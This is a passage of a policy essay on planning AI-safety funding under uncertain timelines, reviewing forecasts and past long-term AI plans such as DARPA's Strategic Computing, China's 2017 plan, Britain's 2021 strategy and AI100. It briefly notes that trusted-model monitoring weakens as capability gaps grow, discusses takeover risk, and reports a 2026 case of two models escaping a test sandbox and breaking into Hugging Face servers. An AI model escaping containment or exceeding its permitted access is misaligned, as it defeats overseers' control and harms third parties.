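With forecasts this far apart, many people in AI safety think a funder should lean towards dates earlier than the one she considers most likely. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that she can switch to longer plans later if it doesn't happen.

The danger comes mainly from speed. If AI systems begin automating AI research soon, capabilities will probably rise faster than they would after a slower start, leaving governments and companies less time to notice and correct problems. Many safety methods also use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one, which works badly when the gap between them grows quickly. However, today's systems learn from human writing and may be easier to align with human values than whatever replaces them.

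Effort does not necessarily do more good in scenarios where AI arrives early, even if those scenarios are more dangerous. In *What timelines to act on*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney shows how the answer depends on the overall level of risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the remaining risk to come from unusually early arrival, where there is still a good chance of preventing it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see little hope if AI comes early, and so may do more good by working on later scenarios where success is achievable. This pattern reflects the same S-shaped curve that led Cook and Corlouer's funder to save when the problem was hard and AGI was distant.

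The premise about neglect seems sounder. If advanced AI arrives in two years, only people already working on the problem will have had time to do much, whereas if it takes twenty, governments and other donors will have joined them. People planning for an early date also know more about whom to influence, since most of the leading companies and politicians will be the same as today.

*Timelines to what?* illustrates this with a numerical example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference afterwards. The post uses a rough estimate, endorsed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI. The estimate places 15 per cent of those decisions' importance before 2029, 45 per cent from 2029 to 2036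 and 40 per cent later. On these figures she should take the degree, because she would give up 15 percentage points and gain 18 (40 per cent of 45).

The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because they are neglected and have clearer targets, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. After rescaling, about 44 per cent of the weight falls before 2029 and 43 per cent from 2029 to 2036. By delaying, she would now give up 44 percentage points to gain about 17, so she should start work at once.

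The multiplier of three is a crude guess adapted from an internal survey on a slightly different question. But any multiplier above 1.2 would reverse the decision, so the argument holds even if early work has only a modest advantage. A more serious weakness is the assumption that her impact, apart from the effect of the degree, is the same every year. A new official rarely has much influence in her first two years, and the campaign for this year's bill needs people who already have it.

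#### Switching later

The premise about switching relies on *option value*, the benefit of keeping choices open. A funder who prepares for transformative AI in 2028 has time to make another plan if it doesn't arrive, while a funder who prepares for 2045 doesn't have that time if it arrives in 2028.

Delaney accepts this but notes an exception for work that needs many steps in sequence, such as building a community or negotiating some kinds of international agreement. The doctoral programme clearly fits this exception. If it takes fifteen years to put graduates in charge of agencies, a foundation that starts the programme in 2027 will have them in place in 2042. If the foundation spends five years on urgent campaigns first, they will not be in place until 2047, which is too late if transformative AI arrives in 2045. Spending more on the programme in 2032 will not recover the lost years.

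The funder also has to recognise when to switch. If every year she expects transformative AI within about three years, a fifteen-year programme will look pointless every year, and after ten years she will have lost a decade of work on it. She can partly remedy this by choosing urgent work that trains people. Staff who learn to draft and defend a bill can teach the next group, so a funder who switches later doesn't have to start from nothing.

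Delaney tentatively finds the reasons to plan for early dates a bit stronger, and suggests planning for the date by which one sees a 30 per cent chance of arrival. A funder can use this rule to decide how much weight to give early dates, but must still choose a forecast. For someone who accepts the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the date is still around 2040. He also thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very early dates and high-school students on later ones.

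### What success is worth at different dates

These arguments mostly concern how much risk a given effort can remove. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that the value of removing that risk also depends on when AI arrives. They use *leverage* to mean how much good an effort does if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is.

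One analysis compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, a current American company will very likely be in the lead, most governments will barely have adopted AI, and safety funders will have more money than they can usefully spend. By 2035, today's leading companies may have fallen behind, and governments will have had years of experience with AI at roughly the current level. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI researchers and funders will understand the problem better, and progress after automation will probably be slower.

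Taylor and MacAskill then separate two kinds of work. One reduces the risk of *AI takeover*, in which AI systems take control from humanity. The other improves what happens if there is no takeover, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. If P is the chance of avoiding takeover and V is how good the future would be in that case, the expected value is P × V. Preventing takeover is therefore worth more when the future it protects would be better, and improving that future is worth more when humanity is more likely to avoid takeover.

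To estimate V, each author guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. Each guess assumes that there has been no takeover and that things have gone well on the lines above it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
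| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting and bargaining well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future (V), as reported | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

From these figures, the note puts the value of the future 30 to 50 per cent higher on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55 to 90 per cent higher than on the 2045 one. The 90 per cent figure appears to rest on an arithmetic error. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which would make 2035 about 75 per cent better than 2045 rather than over 90.

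These are rough judgements. Taylor describes most of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure of his figures for reflecting and bargaining well. Their estimates of V differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. They write that on another day they could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first. They place their confidence in the method, which multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of what it protects.

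The middle date does best because very early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power before anyone can respond, and late arrival gives China a larger role, which they expect to make the future worse. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10, 30 and 50 per cent on the early, middle and late timelines. If it does, she thinks there is about an even chance that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. If the United States dominates instead, she puts that risk at 22 per cent for arrival in 2027 and 7 per cent for arrival in 2045.

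The premise about China is open to doubt because it depends on a forecast of how two political systems will behave two decades from now, and the United States may not remain as open as Taylor assumes. She also raises a possible objection herself, that if AI makes ideas dangerously persuasive, state control over information might protect people from manipulation. If Chinese dominance were no riskier than American dominance, the first line of her estimates would be about 79, 92 and 94 per cent. The 2035 timeline would still rank first, but partly because concern about China also lowers her other estimates for 2045.

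The advice differs for individuals and funders. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point if advanced AI arrives in 2035 should concentrate on a 2027 arrival only if she could reduce the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition, so they favour planning for the early part of a range from two to ten years. Funders should plan for the later part, because nobody could train enough people in two years to use tens of billions of dollars well. With more time, a funder could build organisations and perhaps use AI systems as researchers.

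For work on improving a future without takeover, they favour planning for advanced AI to arrive in ten or more years. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if AI arrives later. They can't tell whether the future will be easier or harder to improve by then, because they expect to understand the problem better but have less influence over whoever is building AI.

A foundation could reasonably plan its expert staff's work around an earlier arrival date than its grants. But it would still have to weight each date by its probability. If it thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035, the difference in probability would outweigh a 50 per cent difference in the value of the future.

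### Planning for the whole range

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to picking a date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that most of them are unsure themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, then thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his median was 2030 and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

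Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord thinks a minister who properly understood such a forecast would sum it up by saying she has no idea when transformative AI will arrive. She should not choose whichever date suits her, or wait for certainty, which will probably come too late to be useful.

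Toby Ord uses writing a book as an example of slow work. A book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he once thought there wasn't time for another after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. But he sees only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book keeps about 80 per cent of the value he would otherwise expect from it. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

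The same calculation lowers the value of the doctoral programme more. On Ord's forecast, transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within fifteen years, so the programme keeps less than half the value of putting its graduates in charge of agencies. Ignoring any junior work its graduates do earlier, it would have to be more than twice as good as a quick alternative to compete. The calculation also slightly overstates the book's value, because it counts a book that takes effect one month before transformative AI as a full success. Ord's forecast also predates METR's report. A funder who now sees an even chance of transformative AI within five years should cut the value of the book by half instead of a fifth.

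Ord also argues that a later arrival would happen in a different world. By 2035, a financial crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies, export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment might have made much stricter regulation politically possible. People who had warned of imminent danger might have lost credibility. He therefore advises people planning for later dates to consider approaches that would fail today and to rely less on ones that depend on current conditions. He also advises them to be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in power, to avoid claims that will discredit them if AI comes late, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

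This is a reason for the foundation to train people who can work under different governments rather than build its plan around one company or one senator. It is also a reason to be careful about what the campaign promises, because supporters who sell a bill as the last chance before 2028 could damage the field's reputation in 2029.

Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may do too little for late arrival. *Timelines to what?* suggests that the AI safety field's present balance between the two may be about right. Delaney points out that nobody seems to have measured it. Mowshowitz applies a test that doesn't depend on the balance. A plan is bad if it needs more time than arrival in 2027 would leave, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Few single projects could pass both parts, but a foundation's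 grants taken together might.

### If the change takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a single arrival date is useful for planning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades. After a better method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

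Their policy advice is to build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, for example by strengthening cyber defences. They oppose trying to keep advanced AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Much of the work of building resilience involves slow changes to institutions, which would be useful on most timelines.

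Critics reply that people are already adopting AI unusually fast. A more important objection is that a dangerous system might not have to spread through the economy before it does harm. If AI research speeds up inside one company, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the most important events could happen before most employers have changed anything. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until much stronger general systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They still disagree about how likely such systems are to arrive soon. For now, each side has evidence, since test scores have risen quickly but the effects are harder to see in data on real-world use.

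Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes the possibility of sudden change more seriously but gives similar advice. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he guessed that transformative systems would first appear between 2029 and 2035. Because regulation tends to lock in early assumptions, he still favours "no regrets" policies, which are worth having whether or not such systems appear. One of his readers objected to waiting because a sensible measure may be harder to pass once AI politics becomes more populist. This is Kingdon's point about windows, and it limits how long a government can wait for better evidence.

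### Work that AI might finish

Slow work may also keep some of its value if advanced AI arrives before the work is finished. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes this argument about research on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Future AI systems may be able to complete research that would take humans decades, but people will need to direct them towards the right questions. An unfinished research agenda could help people do this, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement.

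Readers objected that the companies with the most computing power might not use it on an outsider's agenda, that the AI might not be trustworthy, and that the agenda might be wrong and send the AI in a bad direction. One reader guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten, because the same hours could go to safety work on existing systems or to governance.

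In policy, the argument is strongest for written work. An AI system could finish a half-drafted treaty, compare ways of designing a regulator or update a bill for a new generation of models, and earlier human work would make the results easier to check. It could not give an official ten years of working relationships with her counterparts abroad, or make a legislature trust an agency that did not exist the year before. A foundation that expects capable AI soon could therefore postpone more of the drafting, but it would still have to start developing people and institutions early.

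## Formal plans for AI lasting ten years or more

Governments have made ten-year plans for AI since the early 1980s, and the record of those plans gives some idea of how a new one might fare. The table lists four long plans, all begun when interest in AI was high or rising.

| Plan | Sponsor | Intended length | Commitment | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | US Department of Defense | 10 years | Extra money for computer research | The agency's own managers, and Congress through yearly budgets |
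| One Hundred Year Study on AI, 2014 | Stanford University, using a gift | 100 years | A report every five years | A standing committee of academics |
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | China's State Council | 13 years | Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 | Ministries, through shorter plans |
| National AI Strategy, 2021 | UK government | 10 years | Actions under three headings | Ministers |

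### Strategic Computing and Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would reason by formal logic and understand ordinary language. American politicians already feared Japanese competition, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, used that fear to get a larger budget. In the autumn of 1983 it announced its own ten-year plan, the Strategic Computing Initiative, and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, puts the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion. DARPA therefore got most of the money it had hoped for, but spent much of it on things other than those it had planned.

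Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had designed the plan as a pyramid. The base was infrastructure that all researchers could share. The layers above it were better chips, new kinds of computer that would use those chips, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. DARPA would develop the layers together so that each was ready in time for the one above. The finished machines were supposed to run ten billion instructions a second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person.

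Kahn did not want to promise particular products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he thought research was too uncertain for that and considered the exercise something of a fool's errand. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also knew research was uncertain, but he believed the agency would have to name some products to get more money. The plan therefore came to include three military applications. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, the Army was to get robotic vehicles, the Navy battle-management software, and Air Force pilots a computerised "associate". In Kingdon's terms, Cooper took a proposal specialists had ready and attached it to two things politicians already cared about: the Reagan administration's military build-up and the challenge from Japan.

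The applications helped to win the budget but made the research harder. Under what Roland and Shiman call "the tyranny of the demonstration", the contractor building the robotic vehicle had to show visible progress at scheduled public demonstrations, which took time its engineers could have spent on harder problems.

The plan's two founders, Cooper and Kahn, left in July and September 1985, with eight of the ten years still to run. Seven people led DARPA between 1983 and 1993, including Cooper and one acting director, and most of them had not made the original promises to Congress. The agency also reorganised its computing office in 1986 and split it in 1991.

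The biggest change came after the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in November 1987. He doubted that AI was close to a breakthrough and cut its funding deeply, preferring to back a technology only when it was about to advance quickly. The robotic vehicle lost its funding by the end of the decade. Companies were also losing interest because expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, had proved expensive to maintain.

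Strategic Computing never produced machine intelligence. Its managers dropped the weak parts and kept the strong ones. The strongest was parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. They renamed the effort "high performance computing" and replaced the old goal with a set of scientific "grand challenges". In 1991 Congress passed a law for the new effort, the High-Performance Computing Act.

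#### What lasted

Some of the longest-lasting results came from the bottom of the pyramid. MOSIS, for example, let university researchers send in chip designs and share the cost of a silicon wafer. It began before Strategic Computing and continued long after it. The programme also supported Carnegie Mellon University's work on self-driving vans, one of which steered itself most of the way across the United States in 1995. The shared tools and trained researchers stayed useful after DARPA abandoned the goal that justified them, which is encouraging for a foundation considering a doctoral programme.

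Reviewers of the book were less impressed with the programme as a whole. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, judged its results mixed and suggested that many of its goals were premature. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, noted that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and wondered what might have happened if DARPA had backed networks instead of AI. That comparison is a little unfair, because the web ran on the internet, which DARPA had funded from the beginning and Kahn had helped to design. DARPA's spending on networks took roughly two decades to produce the web, which had not been one of its goals.

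Ten years was also too short to tell which approach to AI would succeed. Roland and Shiman describe a "new connectionism" that influenced the programme in the late 1980s, when some researchers wanted to model computers on the connections between brain cells. It had lost influence again before the programme ended. Neural networks, which grew out of the same idea, are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. An official who checked progress in 1993 against the 1983 targets would have had little reason to keep funding neural networks.

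The most thorough review of Strategic Computing came too late to change the programme. In 1992, when it was almost over, DARPA's computing office approached Roland about writing its history. The office's director then lost his post, and his successor cancelled the contract because he thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies could use a critical one against it. Roland finished the book anyway, without full access to the agency's files. He found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about what its goals had been.

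The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after Japan had spent about $400 million on it. It had trained researchers and built working prototypes, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few companies wanted its specialised machines. Concern about competition from the project had done much to get Strategic Computing funded, but the project turned out not to be much of a threat.

### China's plan of 2017

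China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It too was the product of a boom. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) described frequent AI conferences in the leading cities, investors overwhelmed by chatbot start-ups, and metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI.

The plan set goals for three dates. The figures below come from ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* and the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, except the totals for related industries, which come from the plan itself.

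| Date | China's position in AI | Output of the core AI industry | Output of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the leading countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a lead in some fields | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The output targets are for what companies should produce, so they didn't commit the state to spending a particular sum. They are also easier to check than the goals for China's position. Even the dates confused people at first. The headline of Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) put the general goal five years too early, since the plan expected China to lead only in some fields by 2025.

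Ministries turned the long plan into shorter ones. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year plan for 2018 to 2020, and DigiChina's *Translation* notes that it included concrete measures of progress. The long plan also covered education, and in 2019 the education ministry approved undergraduate degrees in AI at 35 universities. A student who started a four-year degree that autumn would have graduated in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had set off a rush to hire people with that training a few months earlier, so the policy worked without anyone having to predict ChatGPT.

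#### Which targets China met

China passed its 2025 output target early. Officials put the core AI industry at more than 700 billion yuan in 2024, compared with the plan's target of 400 billion. This is weak evidence that the plan worked, because officials choose which companies to count, and AI revenue has risen almost everywhere since 2022, including in countries with no plan.

The goal of leading in some fields also looks roughly right. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed, with each country taking the lead at different times. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) gives the American lead in March 2026 as 2.7 per cent, and adds that China was ahead in publications, citations and industrial robots.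 American companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, but that comparison leaves out state money, which probably matters more in China.

It is harder to say whether China achieved "major breakthroughs in basic theory". Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a month before the plan. Chinese companies are better known for finding cheaper ways to train and run these models. An official could make a case that the goal was met or that it was missed, depending on which they preferred.

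Other parts of the plan became outdated. It listed priorities such as swarm intelligence, in which many simple units work together, but did not single out large language models, which dominated the field five years later. It also predated the US export controls of October 2022, which limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Since then, access to chips has arguably mattered more to Chinese developers than anything in the plan.

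#### AI Plus

China's leaders responded by adding new targets without withdrawing the old ones. Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, and the State Council set out the details in August 2025. The emphasis moved from building an AI industry to using AI in the rest of the economy and society. The targets are for AI agents and devices that run AI to reach more than 70 per cent adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, with a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan also called for carrying out AI Plus in all areas.

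The China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), an entry in a database of Chinese laws, still lists the 2017 plan as valid. The plan's goal of leading the world by 2030 gives ministries and local governments a direction, but they work from newer documents. This has let China change its methods without having to admit that the original plan was out of date. Having the same party and leader in power throughout has also made this easier. The adoption targets may prove as hard to judge as the goal for basic theory, since someone must decide what counts as an AI agent and what counts as using one.

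### Britain's strategy of 2021

In January 2021 the AI Council, a group of experts from universities, companies and the public sector, sent British ministers a roadmap with 16 recommendations, according to CMS's *National AI Strategy*. The UK government followed in September with its *National AI Strategy* (2021), which it presented to Parliament as a "ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower". techUK's *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021) summarises the plan's three headings as investing in the long-term needs of AI research and business, spreading the benefits across industries and regions, and getting the governance of AI right.

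The strategy's assumptions about the coming decade have held up well. AIhub's *UK launches National AI Strategy* (2021) reports two that were not obvious to most voters at the time: that progress would depend on access to people, data, computing power and finance, for which there was fierce global competition, and that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy.

The UK government announced its plan for AI in a press release titled *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*. The plan's actions were much more short-term than that title suggested. The government sorted them into the next three months, the next six months, and a "long term" that began at twelve months. Those featured in the press release included a white paper on regulation, a research programme and a review of the country's future need for computing power. Ministers expected to publish the white paper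 early in 2022, but it came out in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT.

By then the prime minister had changed twice, and a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had taken over AI policy from the department that presented the strategy. Attention moved quickly to the most capable AI models, and before the end of 2023 the government had set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute. In the 2021 strategy, ministers wrote that they took the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously, but they did not propose an institute to study it.

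#### The supercomputer

The review of computing power came out in March 2023, when ChatGPT had made ministers eager to act on AI. It recommended a supercomputer far more powerful than any in Britain and a separate pool of chips for AI researchers, and the government adopted both ideas in that month's budget. This is close to what Kingdon would have predicted, because the government had started the work before the public was interested and had a proposal ready when the policy window opened.

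The UK government chose Edinburgh as the site for the supercomputer in October 2023. Labour won the general election in July 2024 and a month later shelved £1.3 billion that the previous government had promised for the supercomputer and AI chips, saying the money had never been set aside. In June 2025, the Labour government committed up to £750 million to a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

The delay lasted about ten months, a long time for anyone trying to recruit specialists. It also shows that a ten-year strategy does little to protect a ten-year project. Parliament had not passed a law protecting the funding, so the new ministers could reverse the decision with an announcement.

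#### The plan of 2025

Labour published its own plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped the previous government organise its AI safety summit, wrote the plan's 50 recommendations, and Labour said it would take all of them forward. They included special zones for building data centres and a twentyfold increase by 2030 in the computing power available to public researchers. In practice, the plan replaced the 2021 strategy, which was then three years and four months old.

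Clifford's first recommendation was a long-term plan for computing power, backed by a ten-year commitment to invest. The idea is sensible, but the 2023 review had roughly the same purpose. A change of government had made planning start again, although the two parties wanted broadly similar things.

Some projects begun under the old strategy survived because they had become buildings or organisations. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, funded by the previous government, opened in July 2025, and Labour kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. The 2021 strategy had no staff or budget of its own to make abandoning it awkward.

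### A study meant to last a century

The fourth plan, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), did not involve governments. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, organised a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American scientific society. According to AI100, the panel's questions were too big for one study to settle, so Horvitz proposed a study lasting a century. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014.

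Horvitz and his wife Mary funded an endowment, which stays invested so that its returns can pay for the work indefinitely. A spend-down fund, by contrast, gives away all its money by a set date and closes. AI100's account of its founding does not give the size of the gift, but the costs are presumably modest, since the main product is one report every five years.

A standing committee of academics runs the study, and its members change over time. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) explains that the committee sets the study's direction, invites each panel's chair and helps choose the other panel members. Each panel answers the same questions so that readers can compare the reports. The panel members are researchers who build AI or study its effects, and AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021)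 presents this "insider's" perspective as one of the study's distinctive features.

#### How the reports' expectations fared

The 2016 report looked ahead to life in a typical North American city in 2030. The panel expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon, which has happened in some cities but not most. The panel saw no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

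Ten years later, the third panel concluded that risks once seen as pure science fiction were emerging. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes one of the new report's examples. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, without being told to, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This does not quite contradict the 2016 panel, because the panel was writing about the near future and the models were working on a test, not pursuing a lasting goal. But a minister who had relied on the panel's reassurance for ten years would have been badly prepared.

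Stanford News (2019) reported that AI was moving faster than expected and that AI100 had held extra workshops on issues that could not wait for the next five-yearly report. The committee also responded to criticism that the first report had drawn on too narrow a range of people by seeking a panel with more varied perspectives for the second. It chose Michael Littman of Brown University as chair partly because he was good at reconciling different views.

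Littman's panel published its report in September 2021, answering 12 standing questions and two more from the workshops. According to Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the panel identified substantial advances in areas including language processing and warned about people using AI for deliberate deception. But it did not foresee ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 14 months later. The study's timetable scheduled no new report until November 2026. AI100's latest full assessment therefore predated ChatGPT for the first four years after that product made AI a major political issue.

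The 2026 report has 127 pages and comes from a panel of 12 chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. The panel revisited the 2021 predictions and, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), asked why the field's insiders had underestimated scaling, which means building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. Among the sponsors of the other three plans, DARPA changed its goal, China added new targets and Britain wrote a new plan, but none regularly published an account of what it had got wrong.

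Admitting a mistake didn't make the panel's next forecast much safer. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) that the panel now expects scaling to give way to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, because good new data is scarce and the most powerful computing costs too much. Costs have risen, with Infobae putting the price of a leading model at about $5 million in 2021 and $500 million in 2026. But insiders who underestimated scaling once could do so again, and the panel seems aware of this. Its last finding, listed in Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), is that the next five years should surprise us just as much if the current pace continues. The panel also warned that the report would be out of date by the time people read it.

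#### Survival and influence

The endowment has clearly kept AI100 going. AI100 has published all three of its reports roughly on time, despite changes of committee and a complete change in the technology, and has never had to persuade a new minister to fund it. Cooper had to promise Congress robotic vehicles, whereas AI100's committee could ask the same dull questions repeatedly, as a long-term comparison requires.

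There is much less evidence that the AI100 reports have influenced policy. The 2026 report got press coverage in several countries, including a column in the Financial Times, but it is hard to point to a law or budget that any of the reports changed. However, AI100 set out to inform governments, not to lobby them, and a good report might shape how officials think without visibly affecting legislation.

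AI100's largest effect may have come through an offshoot, the AI Index, which is the source of the comparison between American and Chinese models. The Index began inside AI100, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, and is now a separate project. It has covered the field since 2017 and comes out every year, so journalists and officials can find recent figures whenever AI is in the news. Stanford itself describes the Index as a trusted resource for governments and the media. It does seem to turn up in far more policy arguments than AI100, probably in large part because it is published annually.

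### Fixed targets and a duty to review

A list of targets and a duty to review tend to fail in different ways. Targets help raise money and get many organisations working in the same direction, because a legislator can see what she is paying for and a provincial official can see what Beijing wants. But targets reflect what people believed when they set them, even after those beliefs change. In 1988, DARPA's managers had to either keep working on a vehicle they had come to think was premature or abandon the promise that had won the budget. China's planners could meet their output target whether or not it still measured anything important.

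A duty to review lasts better because it doesn't depend on any one forecast. AI100's questions about what AI can do and what could go wrong made as much sense in 2026 as in 2016. But nobody has to act on the answers, and the people who control funding can ignore even an accurate, independent and well-written review.

Some governments require ministers to respond to independent advice. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government must publish a response. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but only in public. Unlike Britain's AI strategy, the Act has survived several changes of government, although most parties accepted the climate target and scientists knew how to measure emissions.

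AI policy has no standard measure comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide in climate policy. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in 2025, Nicklas Berild Lundblad suggested measures such as the percentage of jobs displaced or the length of the tasks that AI can do on its own. He wanted a permanent observatory to work out what policymakers should do at different levels of each, much as climate scientists describe a world that is one, two or three degrees warmer. This would suit planners who disagree about dates, because a policy could take effect when AI reached a certain level, whether in 2028 or 2040. Lundblad also argued that regulators should not react to short-term shifts. He works for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how soon regulation comes, so that advice calls for more caution than his proposal for an observatory.

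An observatory would also need to report more often than AI100 does. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right about the pace of progress, reports five years apart could miss the whole period in which companies automate AI research. Yearly reports, with extra ones after major events, would cost more, but still far less than a supercomputer.

The foundation with one project to fund could use both methods in its doctoral programme. It could fix in advance whatever would be harmful to interrupt, by setting aside each student's full grant on the day she starts so that no later director can withdraw it halfway through. It could leave the research topics open, have outsiders review them before each new intake, and require the trustees to answer the reviews in writing. A programme designed this way in 2021 would not have predicted ChatGPT, but it could have changed what it taught by autumn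 2023.

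## Three decades of funding for the conservative legal movement

In law, American conservatives tried something like the doctoral programme. From the 1970s, a handful of foundations paid for professorships, fellowships and student societies, hoping to change how the next generation of lawyers and judges thought. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) examined the results in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how to build a field of research on the risks of advanced AI. The political scientist Steven Teles had used the funders' archives to write a history of the effort, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than fifty histories for his project and thought Teles's might be the most impressive.

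### Why appointing judges was not enough

After Richard Nixon's landslide re-election in 1972, his aide Patrick Buchanan said that Nixon's four appointments had "all but recaptured" the Supreme Court from the left, according to the Washington Examiner's *Justice for All?* In January 1973 the court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, and three of Nixon's four appointees voted with the majority.

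Teles's explanation is that liberal ideas had taken hold in the institutions around the courts. According to Claremont Review of Books, the number of full-time law professors grew by nearly 250 per cent between 1962 and 1977, so law schools were hiring fastest just as their graduates were moving left. The Ford Foundation paid for liberal law firms and for clinics where students worked unpaid on similar cases. A Republican president had to choose judges from the profession that these schools had trained. In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2009) concluded that lasting legal change needs a supply of trained advocates and judges as well as public demand.

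### The law firms that failed

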